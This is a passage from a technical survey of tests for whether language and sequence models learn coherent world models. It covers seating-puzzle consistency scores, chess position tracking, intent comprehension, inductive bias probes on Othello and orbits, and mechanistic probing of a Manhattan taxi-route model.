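The compression test on taxi routes needs a model's probability for every token. Vafa and colleagues did not have these probabilities for the large language models they wanted to test, because they could only send text and read the replies. They therefore tested acceptance by asking the model a question. In the seating puzzle, they gave a model a list of statements about who sits where, added one more, and asked whether it was consistent with the list. The model accepts the statement if it answers yes.

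Vafa and colleagues also encouraged each model to write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This would have made probabilities hard to use even if they had been available, because a model can reach the same answer through a vast number of chains of reasoning, and the probability of the answer is the sum over all of them. They took the most probable token at each step, so every question produced one chain and one answer.

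The taxi test counts a turn as accepted if the model might generate it, whereas this test has the model evaluate statements it didn't write. A model could evaluate such statements poorly and still rarely contradict itself in the text it generates.

### Two lists that leave the same arrangements

The three people are A, B and C, and BAC means that B is in seat 1, A in seat 2 and C in seat 3. The statement "A is in seat 2" leaves two possible arrangements, BAC and CAB. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because B and C must then sit at the ends. Both statements therefore lead to the same state, and any further statement is consistent with both or with neither. For example, "B is in seat 1" is consistent with both, and "C is in seat 2" with neither. A model fails the compression test if it rejects "C is in seat 2" after the first statement but accepts it after the second, perhaps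 because it did not infer that A must be in the middle.

To produce such pairs, Vafa and colleagues drew up to two random statements and defined the state as the set of arrangements consistent with them. They then built two new lists for that state, adding random statements that ruled out none of its arrangements until each list had ruled out all the others. They drew five more statements and asked the model about each one twice, once after each list. The state scored 0 if the model's two answers differed for any of the five.

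In the distinction test, the two lists of statements leave different arrangements possible. For example, the model should accept "B is two seats away from C" after "A is in seat 2" but reject it after "A is in seat 1". The puzzle is small enough to compute the whole true boundary, but testing each statement requires a query to the model, so the researchers sampled five statements from the boundary. They did not measure distinction precision because finding the model's own boundary would have taken too many queries.

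### Scores from 2024

Vafa and colleagues first checked whether the models could solve the puzzle when the statements left only one arrangement. They then ran the two tests on 100 sampled states. All the scores are percentages:

| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77 | 8 | 42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98 | 25 | 57 |
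| Mixtral (8x22B) | 88 | 35 | 57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 21 | 56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but gave matching answers for only 21% of the states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a language model can do well at a logic task without a coherent world model. They report similar results with five people.

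The paper gives inconsistent figures for the best compression score. The text says that no model exceeds 40%, and the appendix says that none exceeds 35%, but the table gives 53% for the larger Qwen model. Both statements would be true without that row, so they may have been written before the model was added. The discrepancy matters because 53% is far enough above GPT-4's 21% that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

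Two simple strategies provide baselines for the scores. A model that always answered yes would match the uniform model from the disk game, scoring 100% for compression and 0% for recall. A model that answered yes or no with equal probability would score about 3% for compression, since five pairs of answers would have to match, and 25% for recall. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on compression, but its recall of 18% is below that of random answers. It probably gave one answer more often than the other, which makes answers match more often without any knowledge of the seats.

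### How much a single mistake counts

As in the taxi test, one mismatch is enough to fail, so occasional mistakes lower the compression score a great deal. Suppose a model judges each statement wrongly with probability e, independently of its other answers. Its two answers about a statement differ if exactly one of them is wrong, so the expected score is

(1 − 2e(1 − e))⁵.

A model that is right 95% of the time would score only 61%, but it would be hard to call its picture of three people in three seats incoherent.

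But GPT-4's score is too low to be explained by rare mistakes. By the same formula, its score of 21% corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. Its recall of 56% corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, since a model has to get two answers right to find a real difference. Both rates are high for a puzzle with six arrangements, although the formula doesn't distinguish misunderstanding the rules from careless reasoning.

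The comparison with fully specified puzzles also exaggerates the contrast, because finding the one remaining arrangement is a different task from deciding whether a statement fits any of several. When several arrangements remain, a model may confuse statements that could be true with statements that must be true. For example, after "A is in seat 2", "B is in seat 1" could be true but doesn't have to be. A model that always accepted only statements that must be true would miss some real differences between states and lose recall. It would still pass the compression test, because which statements must be true also depends only on the state. This confusion can therefore explain a low compression score only if the model switches between the two readings.

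If the puzzle uses only the two kinds of statement quoted above, it has just 19 possible states, so the 100 draws include many repeats. Checking only five statements also makes the compression scores upper bounds, as sampling did for the taxi models.

All eight models are now old, and their 2024 scores can't be assumed to hold for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The puzzle has only six possible arrangements, so a model that wrote them all down and crossed out the excluded ones would score 100% on every measure. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* gives an indirect reason to expect improvement. In this 2026 benchmark, which describes scenes in text with coordinates, explicit spatial reasoning raised scores significantly, although the models still fell short in keeping the whole scene consistent. A seating puzzle with more people would be a better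 test of recent models, since ten people can sit in more than 3.6 million ways.

### Asking a model to write down the state

Chess allows a more direct test, because a standard notation called FEN describes a whole position in one line of text. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 real games from Lichess and asked it to write the resulting position in FEN.

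Harang and colleagues score each answer by comparing the sequences of moves allowed on its board with those allowed on the correct board. For a given length m, the two boards count as the same state if they allow the same sequences of m moves. A failure is a sequence that is legal on one board and illegal on the other. Counting wrong characters would be a poor way to score the answers, because a board that is missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but isn't a possible chess position.

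Their precision score starts from the predicted board S̃. A program picks a legal move at random, plays it, picks another, and so on for m moves, then checks whether the whole sequence is also legal on the true board S:

pₘ(S, S̃) = the probability that a random m-move sequence from S̃ is legal from S.

Recall is the same measure with the two boards swapped. If the predicted board leaves out a knight, recall falls more than precision, because nearly all the moves that board still allows are legal on the true board.

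Long sequences are hard to sample this way. If a share p of the moves is legal on both boards at every step, the score is pᵐ, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. A program that samples whole sequences needs roughly 1/pₘ of them before it can expect to find even one that is legal on both boards. Harang and colleagues estimate each step separately instead. At step i, they take the sequences that are still legal on both boards, find the share vᵢ of next moves that keeps them legal, and multiply the shares together:

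pₘ = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ.

When the share is the same at every step, the number of samples needed grows with the square of m.

With sequences of four moves, GPT-4o's average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves, so GPT-4o was far better than chance on short games. If each of the four steps contributed equally, GPT-4o's scores imply that about 88% of the moves on its predicted boards were legal on the true board in the shortest games, and about 35% in the longest.

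Harang and colleagues also write that the probability of a legal next move remains close to one. If this refers to moves on the predicted boards, it is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.015, because the two boards would have to agree almost perfectly on the first move and then on only about a quarter of the moves at each later step. If it refers to moves that GPT-4o would play, the result resembles the one for taxi routes, where nearly every next turn was valid but the longer tests revealed errors.

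The test has a weakness that the seating puzzle lacks, because a model may track a position well enough to play but make mistakes when converting it to FEN. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove a failure to track the state, and that the wording of the prompt can change the results substantially. A correct board after 50 moves would still be strong evidence of state tracking.

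### The same request in different words

Most requests to a language model have no board or seating plan behind them, but the idea of a state still applies if two requests ask for the same thing. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, treat the user's intent as the state. "What's the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" express the same intent, so a model should give the same distribution of answers to both. Let τ(p) be the intent of a prompt p and π(· | p) the model's distribution of responses. Their definition has two conditions:

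- if τ(p₁) = τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) = π(· | p₂);
- if τ(p₁) ≠ τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) ≠ π(· | p₂).

The first condition corresponds to compression and the second to distinction. Exact equality is too strict for free text, where "3" and "three" are the same answer, so they also define versions that compare the value of each response and allow a small distance between the distributions.

One measure of consistency gives a degree rather than a pass or fail. It splits the variance of a model's responses into shares due to differences in intent, differences in wording, and variation that remains when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model estimates travel costs for two trips, each worded in two ways. Its average estimates are 10 and 12 for the first trip and 20 and 22 for the second, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4. The trip averages are 11 and 21, so the variance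 between intents is 25. The variance between wordings is 1, and adding the 4 from repeated answers brings the total to 30. Intent accounts for about 83% of the total, wording for 3% and the remainder for 13%.

Kunievsky and Evans translated prompts through a series of dissimilar languages and back into English to get different wordings with the same meaning. They tested five models from Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma families on questions about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Intent usually accounted for a larger share of the variance in the larger models of each family, but the gains were uneven across subjects and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The shares due to intent and wording can both rise only if the remaining share falls, so part of the apparent gain in understanding may come from larger models giving less random answers.

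The shares also depend on the choice of prompts. Two very different trips produce more variance between intents than two similar ones, even if the model handles the wording equally well. Repeated translation can also change a prompt's meaning, so a model that responded to the change would look oversensitive to wording.

Like the compression test, this measure doesn't check whether the answers are true. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. If asked about 2023, it may give the same outdated answer however someone phrases the question, and the measure would count that as understanding the intent.

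*World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, by Wolfram and Schein, tests whether GPT-4o's errors agree with one another, as they should if its answers reflect a single picture of the world. For example, a model that dates a town's founding ten years too late should also date its centenary ten years too late. The test compares answers to prompts that rely on the same underlying information, and the model fails if no single picture would produce all of those answers. Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of phrasing or language, but often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts asked about the same information.

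This suggests that rewording is a rather easy test. A model can treat paraphrases alike and still draw on different information when a question takes another form. Inconsistent mistakes are not conclusive either, since a model could have the right founding date but get the centenary wrong through an arithmetic error.

Laufer and Kleinberg's framework, which compares a model's probabilities with an automaton, applies to rules that cover only part of what a model writes, such as grammar or the avoidance of hateful language. For example, a rule might let a reply mention a customer's name at most once. Its automaton needs one state for replies that haven't yet mentioned the name, another for replies that have, and a reject state. A half-written recipe and a half-written tax guide are then in the same state if neither contains the name. Nobody would want a model to continue them in the same way,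 so a useful comparison has to look at the probability the model gives to continuations that break the rule. The model fails if it treats two such replies too differently in this respect, or if it doesn't treat a second mention of the name differently from a first. Laufer and Kleinberg tested their framework on transformers trained on synthetic languages, so it has not yet been used to measure how well commercial chatbots follow rules of this kind.

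### A language model that learns a city from sentences

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, gave a general language model a navigation test. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on descriptions of an invented city. The city is a square grid, 100 km on each side, with a road every kilometre and 1,024 named places. Travel is faster on some roads than on others.

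The first stage of training used sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between two places. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model estimated the distances between the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. The second stage used shortest routes written in words, such as going east on a named road for 3 km, then north on another. For 200 of the places, the training data included routes to and from other places but none between any two of the 200. The model gave the exact shortest route between these places 84% of the time, and 96% of the roads it chose were available at that point in the route.

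When the training routes left out all 200 places, the model never found the exact shortest route between them. A model that had skipped the first stage produced routes that ended 50 km from the destination on average. This model's routes ended about 10 km away, so it had learned roughly where the places were from the sentences about distances and bearings.

Xia and colleagues then took 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly and changed one step, always the one on the fastest road. The state is the traveller's position and destination, as in Manhattan. The model fails if it names a road that isn't available at the current position, or if the route ends somewhere other than the destination:

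| Change to the step | Next road valid | Later roads valid | Average distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 km |
| Different road | 12% | 63% | 27 km |
| Different distance | 59% | 78% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 75% | 56 km |

The perfect scores in the first row follow from the choice of routes. In the other rows the scores collapse, as they did for the shortest-path models in Manhattan. A model choosing at random among the city's 200 or so roads would name a valid one about 1% of the time, so 12% is better than guessing but useless for navigation.

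The model recovered more often when the change began and ended at points where many training routes turn. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of the road network is probably fragmented and local. As with the Manhattan detours, the model could produce the same result by losing track of its position on unfamiliar routes.

The state probe estimated the traveller's position from the model's activations at each step of a route, with an average error of 3 km. That error is small for a city 100 km wide, and the statistical fit was almost perfect, but the roads are only 1 km apart. If the model's own information about position were no more precise than the probe's estimates, it would often name a road a few blocks away. Its 96% score on ordinary routes must therefore come either from more precise information that the probe missed or from learned patterns of common turns, which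 would help little after a change of road.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about chatbots than its starting point suggests. Training on the invented city destroyed the model's general language abilities, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, so it was a specialised navigation model by the time they tested it.

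## What a trained model carries over to new tasks

A person who knows a city's map and learns the fare zones of a few addresses could sensibly guess the zones of others, and their guess for a street corner would not depend on the route they took to it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to sequence models by fitting a trained model to a few examples of a new task and checking whether its predictions for other inputs depend on the underlying states of the world.

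Many functions fit any set of examples equally well, so examples alone can't determine what a learner should guess about new cases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those functions over others. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, roughly no learner beats any other on new cases when performance is averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A learner that does well on one family of tasks must therefore have a bias that suits that family. If the tasks all concern the same world, the right bias is towards functions whose output depends only on that world's state.

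Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. It works as follows when the world has finitely many states:

1. Choose a candidate world, meaning a rule φ that assigns a state to every input. Here an input is a prefix.
2. Invent a task by giving each state a random output, 0 or 1, and label 100 inputs accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on these examples, which means continuing its training with the new outputs as targets. Record its predictions for other inputs.
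4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The probe measures only whether the predictions depend on the state. It does not measure accuracy, because the examples may not determine the correct output for every state.

### Two scores for a finite world

Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the model makes for an input x after fine-tuning on a dataset D. The first score, R-IB, measures whether the model respects states, and the second, D-IB, whether it distinguishes them:

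R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

The probabilities are averages over random pairs of inputs and random datasets.

The simplest world in the experiments is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The frog starts at position 1. "Right" takes it to position 2, and so does "right, right, left", while "right, right" takes it to position 3. Suppose four copies of a model, each fine-tuned on a different task, make these predictions:

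| Input | Position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two inputs lead to the same position and get the same prediction in three of the four tasks, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with the third input across the four tasks gives eight comparisons. The predictions match in five and differ in three, so D-IB is 3/8.

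Even a perfect learner would give two different positions the same output about half the time, because the outputs are random. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With the obvious rescaling, 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, the example's scores become 0.5 and 0.75. A model that always predicts 0 then gets 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB, while one that guesses at random gets 0 for R-IB and 1 for D-IB, so neither score is very informative on its own.

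### Positions in a row and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures. Besides the transformer, these were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned controls over what it remembers), and Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also update a memory token by token. They trained each on next-token prediction, then applied the probe. They also applied it to networks with random weights. In the table, the score of the random network comes before the arrow and that of the trained one after it:

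| Architecture | Row of five, R-IB | Row of five, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

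In the row of five positions, every trained model's top prediction was always a legal move. All the models scored well on the probe when the row had two positions, but their scores fell as the row grew to five. The transformer did worst. These are poor results for such a small world. The 100 examples provide about 20 for each position, and a learner that tracked the frog's position would need only one per position.

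All five models did worse on D-IB in Othello than in the row, but four of them had a higher R-IB in Othello. Vafa and colleagues' statement that all the models did worse on Othello is therefore true only of D-IB. They conclude that the models don't use the board as an inductive bias, although the models' top moves are legal more than 99% of the time.

The transformer's results make that conclusion less secure. Training on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, so the untrained network did better by this measure. The choice of inputs may be partly responsible. The inputs come from 210 ten-move openings that all use the same ten squares in different orders. This is meant to stop a model from identifying a board by the set of squares played, but it works only for complete openings. Nine tenths of the inputs are shorter, and many of them use different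 sets of squares. An untrained transformer's attention averages almost evenly over earlier moves, so it may come close to sorting inputs by the set of squares played.

### Whether the scores predict success on real tasks

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello models on three meaningful tasks: predicting which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top half of the board than in the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Next-token training helped every architecture on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy on the first rose from 75% to 96%. Every architecture therefore carried over something useful about the board, even the one whose probe scores had not improved.

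The paper reports that models with better probe scores do better on these tasks. As evidence, it gives correlations between task performance and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but omits their signs. When recomputed from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse performance. They are −0.96 for the edge task and about −0.48 for the first task, which match the reported sizes of 0.960 and 0.477.

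The random recurrent network accounts for much of this. Its predictions are close to guesses, so its D-IB is 0.99, which makes the ratio's denominator nearly zero. Its ratio is therefore about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. The correlation remains negative among the five trained models, but five models are too few to establish a trend. The ratio summarizes the two scores badly, and these figures don't support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

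### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems. In the best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn that force.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model predicted orbits very well. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

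The state of a planet and its sun consists of six numbers, namely the two masses and the two coordinates each of relative position and relative velocity. Each invented task used a linear function of these numbers as its output. Exact agreement between predictions is too strict for continuous outputs, so the probe measures how close they are:

Î(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ].

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues fitted a simple model, called an oracle, directly to the true states. The transformer should make similar predictions for inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle, but it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

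They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the two bodies and G is a constant. With labels for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers used 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. It returned formulas such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all. A method that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states led the same search to Newton's law every time.

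Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to fit each of five samples of galaxies, all drawn at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions on a single test set. The search returned five different formulas, and they say the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions, so the search finds a different bad fit each time. The five formulas are not evidence of five laws inside the model, though its predictions are still wrong.

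Another problem is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in the simulation, because the planets have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass and the stars they orbit have at least half of it. Two planets of very different mass can therefore follow practically the same path. A model could predict their positions perfectly without distinguishing between them, even though the forces on them can differ by a factor of 10,000.

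Two features of the experiments partly answer this objection. For the force formulas, the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test system, enough to determine the masses' contribution in that system. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal those masses. Its probe scores were again poor and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, a failure that missing information about mass can't explain.

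A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt did not mention forces, but a single constant divided by r² would have fitted all the numbers within a system. Most of the predictions were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

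### Merging states that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that models confuse states that allow the same next moves. In the row of five, the frog can move either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, but can't go left from 1 or right from 5. Choosing a legal next move therefore requires only three groups, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. (Recurrent networks have to carry the exact position forward in memory, while a transformer can work it out again from the whole prefix at each step. This may be why the transformer scored lowest.)

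To test the idea, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. If the models group states by legal moves, D-IB should be lower for the same-move pairs. It was lower for all five architectures in both worlds, and they report that every gap is statistically significant. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.63 for same-move pairs and 0.71 for the others in the row, and 0.46 and 0.63 in Othello. The models only partly merge states with the same legal moves, since D-IB for those pairs would be 0 if they merged them completely.

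States that allow the same moves tend to be similar in other ways. In the row, two positions from the middle group are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for two positions from different groups. A model that only generalised to nearby positions would therefore produce the same kind of gap between same-group and different-group pairs. Comparing pairs that are equally far apart, such as 2 and 3 (same group) with 1 and 2 (different groups), would separate the effect of group from the effect of distance.

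In a more direct demonstration using Othello, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model trained on a million games to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but even then it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They infer that the model recovers just enough of the board to calculate the next move.

Correct legal moves are therefore not good evidence that a board reconstructed from such a model has the right discs. A disc of the wrong colour may not affect the next move but may change which moves are legal five turns later, or who is winning. The inference about the model itself is weaker, because one wrong square out of 64 makes a board count as wrong, and many single errors leave the legal moves unchanged. A fair baseline would put the same number of errors on random squares of the true board and count how often the legal moves stay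 the same. Beckmann and colleagues found related evidence in the Manhattan random-walk model, which internally groups intersections by their legal moves.

### How the probe differs from compression and distinction

R-IB resembles the compression test and D-IB resembles distinction recall, but the probe needs the state of each input and not a list of valid continuations, so it also works for continuous or random worlds. The distinction test can't distinguish the fair coin from the biased one, but the probe can, by assigning them different outputs. The probe also has no acceptance threshold, and one mismatch doesn't make a whole pair fail.

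However, its results depend on the fine-tuning. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A model that has seen few examples tends to predict nearly the same output for every input, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. No number of examples is obviously correct, and a different choice could change how architectures compare.

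The two kinds of test can also disagree. A model that makes rare errors on long routes may fail the compression test and still generalise by state on a new task. Conversely, the version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games scored 98% on the compression test, while the transformer here, also trained on 20 million games, showed little sign of using the board when fine-tuned. They are different networks, so the comparison is loose. But a model that tracks the board to choose moves can still have easier features to use, such as the last square played, when it is trained on a new task.

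### What fine-tuning can hide

The probe may measure only what fine-tuning can easily reach, rather than what the model has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. The new output layer starts with random weights, so the first updates are noisy and may distort the layers below. The paper proposes leaving the model unchanged and training only a linear probe on its activations.

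A study that repeated the orbit experiment reports that the inverse-square law can be read from the unmodified model. On test systems outside the training range, physical quantities read from the model correlated above 0.90 with their true values, while methods that adapt the model could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers changed a great deal. The model stopped relying on features that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and used constants such as mass instead.

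Internò and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which fine-tuning adds knowledge instead of hiding it. In a simulated supernova, full fine-tuning appeared to recover the energy accurately even though the original models had predicted badly.

Their criticism applies most directly to the force predictions. R-IB and D-IB also depend on fine-tuned copies of the model, but they don't score accuracy on a single physical quantity. Vafa and colleagues also point out that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a linear probe doesn't show which of them the model uses.

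An experiment with a known map supports the distinction between having knowledge and being able to extend it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it their coordinates. A map of the world was visible in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles helped the model answer all the other kinds of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distances helped with none. The model had the same map in both cases, so the choice of task determined whether the new knowledge spread. Park added new places rather than new tasks for existing places, but the result shows that poor generalisation after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a map is missing.

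Someone who plans to fine-tune a model may not care whether it lacks some knowledge or has knowledge that fine-tuning can't reach, since either way the knowledge won't help with the new task. Vafa and colleagues therefore have good reason to measure what fine-tuning can reach, but this measurement is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that the orbit model has pieced together heuristics and has no compact model of the world.

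### Newton's world or Kepler's

Like the distinction test, the probe needs a candidate world in advance, and a low score doesn't reveal what the model uses instead. This matters for the orbits because more than one theory predicts them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simplified orbits. They used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that the models learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could see.

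With only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999 (R² is the share of the variation that the readings explain). This makes sense, because over a short time step Δt Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the remaining correction is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse became readable, with an R² of about 0.998. That model appears to use a Keplerian method, fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it. It also predicted more accurately than the Newtonian model.

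Liu and colleagues explain the original model's failure differently. Its 7,000 bins per coordinate start out as unrelated vectors, so the model initially has no information about which bins are close in space. In the released model, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and they argue that a model can't compute distances, let alone forces, from such imprecise vectors. But the same model predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999, so it must represent precise spatial information in some form beyond those input vectors.

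They didn't run the inductive bias probe on their own models, so it is unknown whether their Newtonian model would generalise better to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also didn't test their model against Kepler's world model. That would require new tasks whose outputs depend on the shape of the ellipse and the planet's position on it. A good score on those tasks would show that the model had learned a coherent world model, though a less useful one than Newton's.

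## What inspecting the Manhattan model's internals shows

A model that has learned the streets wrongly and one that has failed to track its position can produce the same invalid route, so telling these errors apart requires looking inside the model. The compression, distinction and detour tests of Vafa and colleagues use only the model's outputs. MIT's press release nevertheless presented the Manhattan results as a finding about the model's internals, describing a model that gives near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

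In a preprint of September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the large random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues had released, whose routes had produced the tangled street map. They concluded that the model contains a faithful map of Manhattan but sometimes fails to track its position on that map. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had already argued that a training objective reveals little about how a model meets it.

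### Reading and changing the taxi's position

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 1,600 entries in this model. Each of the 48 layers adds its results to these numbers, and the model computes its prediction from the final version. One can picture the list as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions.

If the model tracks the taxi's location, this point should shift in a consistent way whenever the taxi is at a given intersection. To find the shift, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the residual stream over many visits to the intersection and subtracted the overall average. This difference is an arrow in the 1,600-dimensional space, called a feature direction. They calculated one for each of 4,516 intersections.

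Choosing the intersection whose average residual stream was closest to the current one gave the taxi's correct position 99.7% of the time at layer 18, on rides the model had not seen. In a separate set of 6,000 rides, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

These readings alone would add little, because Vafa and colleagues' state probe had already reached 99%, and a probe can detect information that a model never uses. Beckmann and colleagues therefore changed the encoded position to see whether the model's next move changed with it. They looked for pairs of intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. The destination might be east of X and north of T. They gave the model a ride that ends at X, subtracted X's direction from the residual stream at layer 11 and added T's. If the model uses this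 information, it should now go north.

With the edit, the model chose the move that was right for T in 93% of 200 trial scenes. Without the edit it never chose that move, and when the edit used random intersections it chose it only 8% of the time. Across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections.

The edits were 1.5 times as large as the model's own average shifts. At that average size, they worked in 76.5% of the trial scenes. The main figure therefore somewhat overstates how closely the edits match the model's normal operation, but the position signal clearly affects its moves.

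### Which streets exist and where they lead

A map also has to include the streets leaving each intersection. Beckmann and colleagues took the average residual stream for an intersection at layer 31 and fed it into the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. They counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set of legal moves would be right for only 9.6%.

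The researchers used two tests to check whether the model also encodes where the streets lead. In the steering test, they ran the model on a short artificial ride and replaced most of its activations with averages. They then added one intersection's direction to the residual stream, gave the model a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

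The probing test uses ordinary rides and eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe predicts which intersection the taxi would reach by moving in that direction, even if the taxi goes another way. Beckmann and colleagues trained the probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest. The probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of about 114,000 pairs of a position and a move. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right only 0.03% of the time.

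A trained probe might supply part of the answer itself. On a regular grid, a rule such as "one block north" works at many intersections, so a probe could learn it even if the model stored only positions. The steering test avoids this problem because it doesn't train anything to predict the next intersection.

But the steering test has a weakness too. In a smaller random-walk model that Beckmann and colleagues trained, the steering score (top five) fell from 59% to 32% late in training, while the probing score rose from 72% to 83%. They therefore prefer the probing test and treat a high steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a model encodes the streets. This preference calls for some caution because they formed it after seeing the results, although the large random-walk model does well on both tests.

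### A signal for the direction of the destination

The model also encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination, in a signal that Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. The signal lies in a plane of the 1,600-dimensional space, where the angle corresponds to a compass bearing. On unseen rides, the angle gave the destination's bearing with a median error of 18°.

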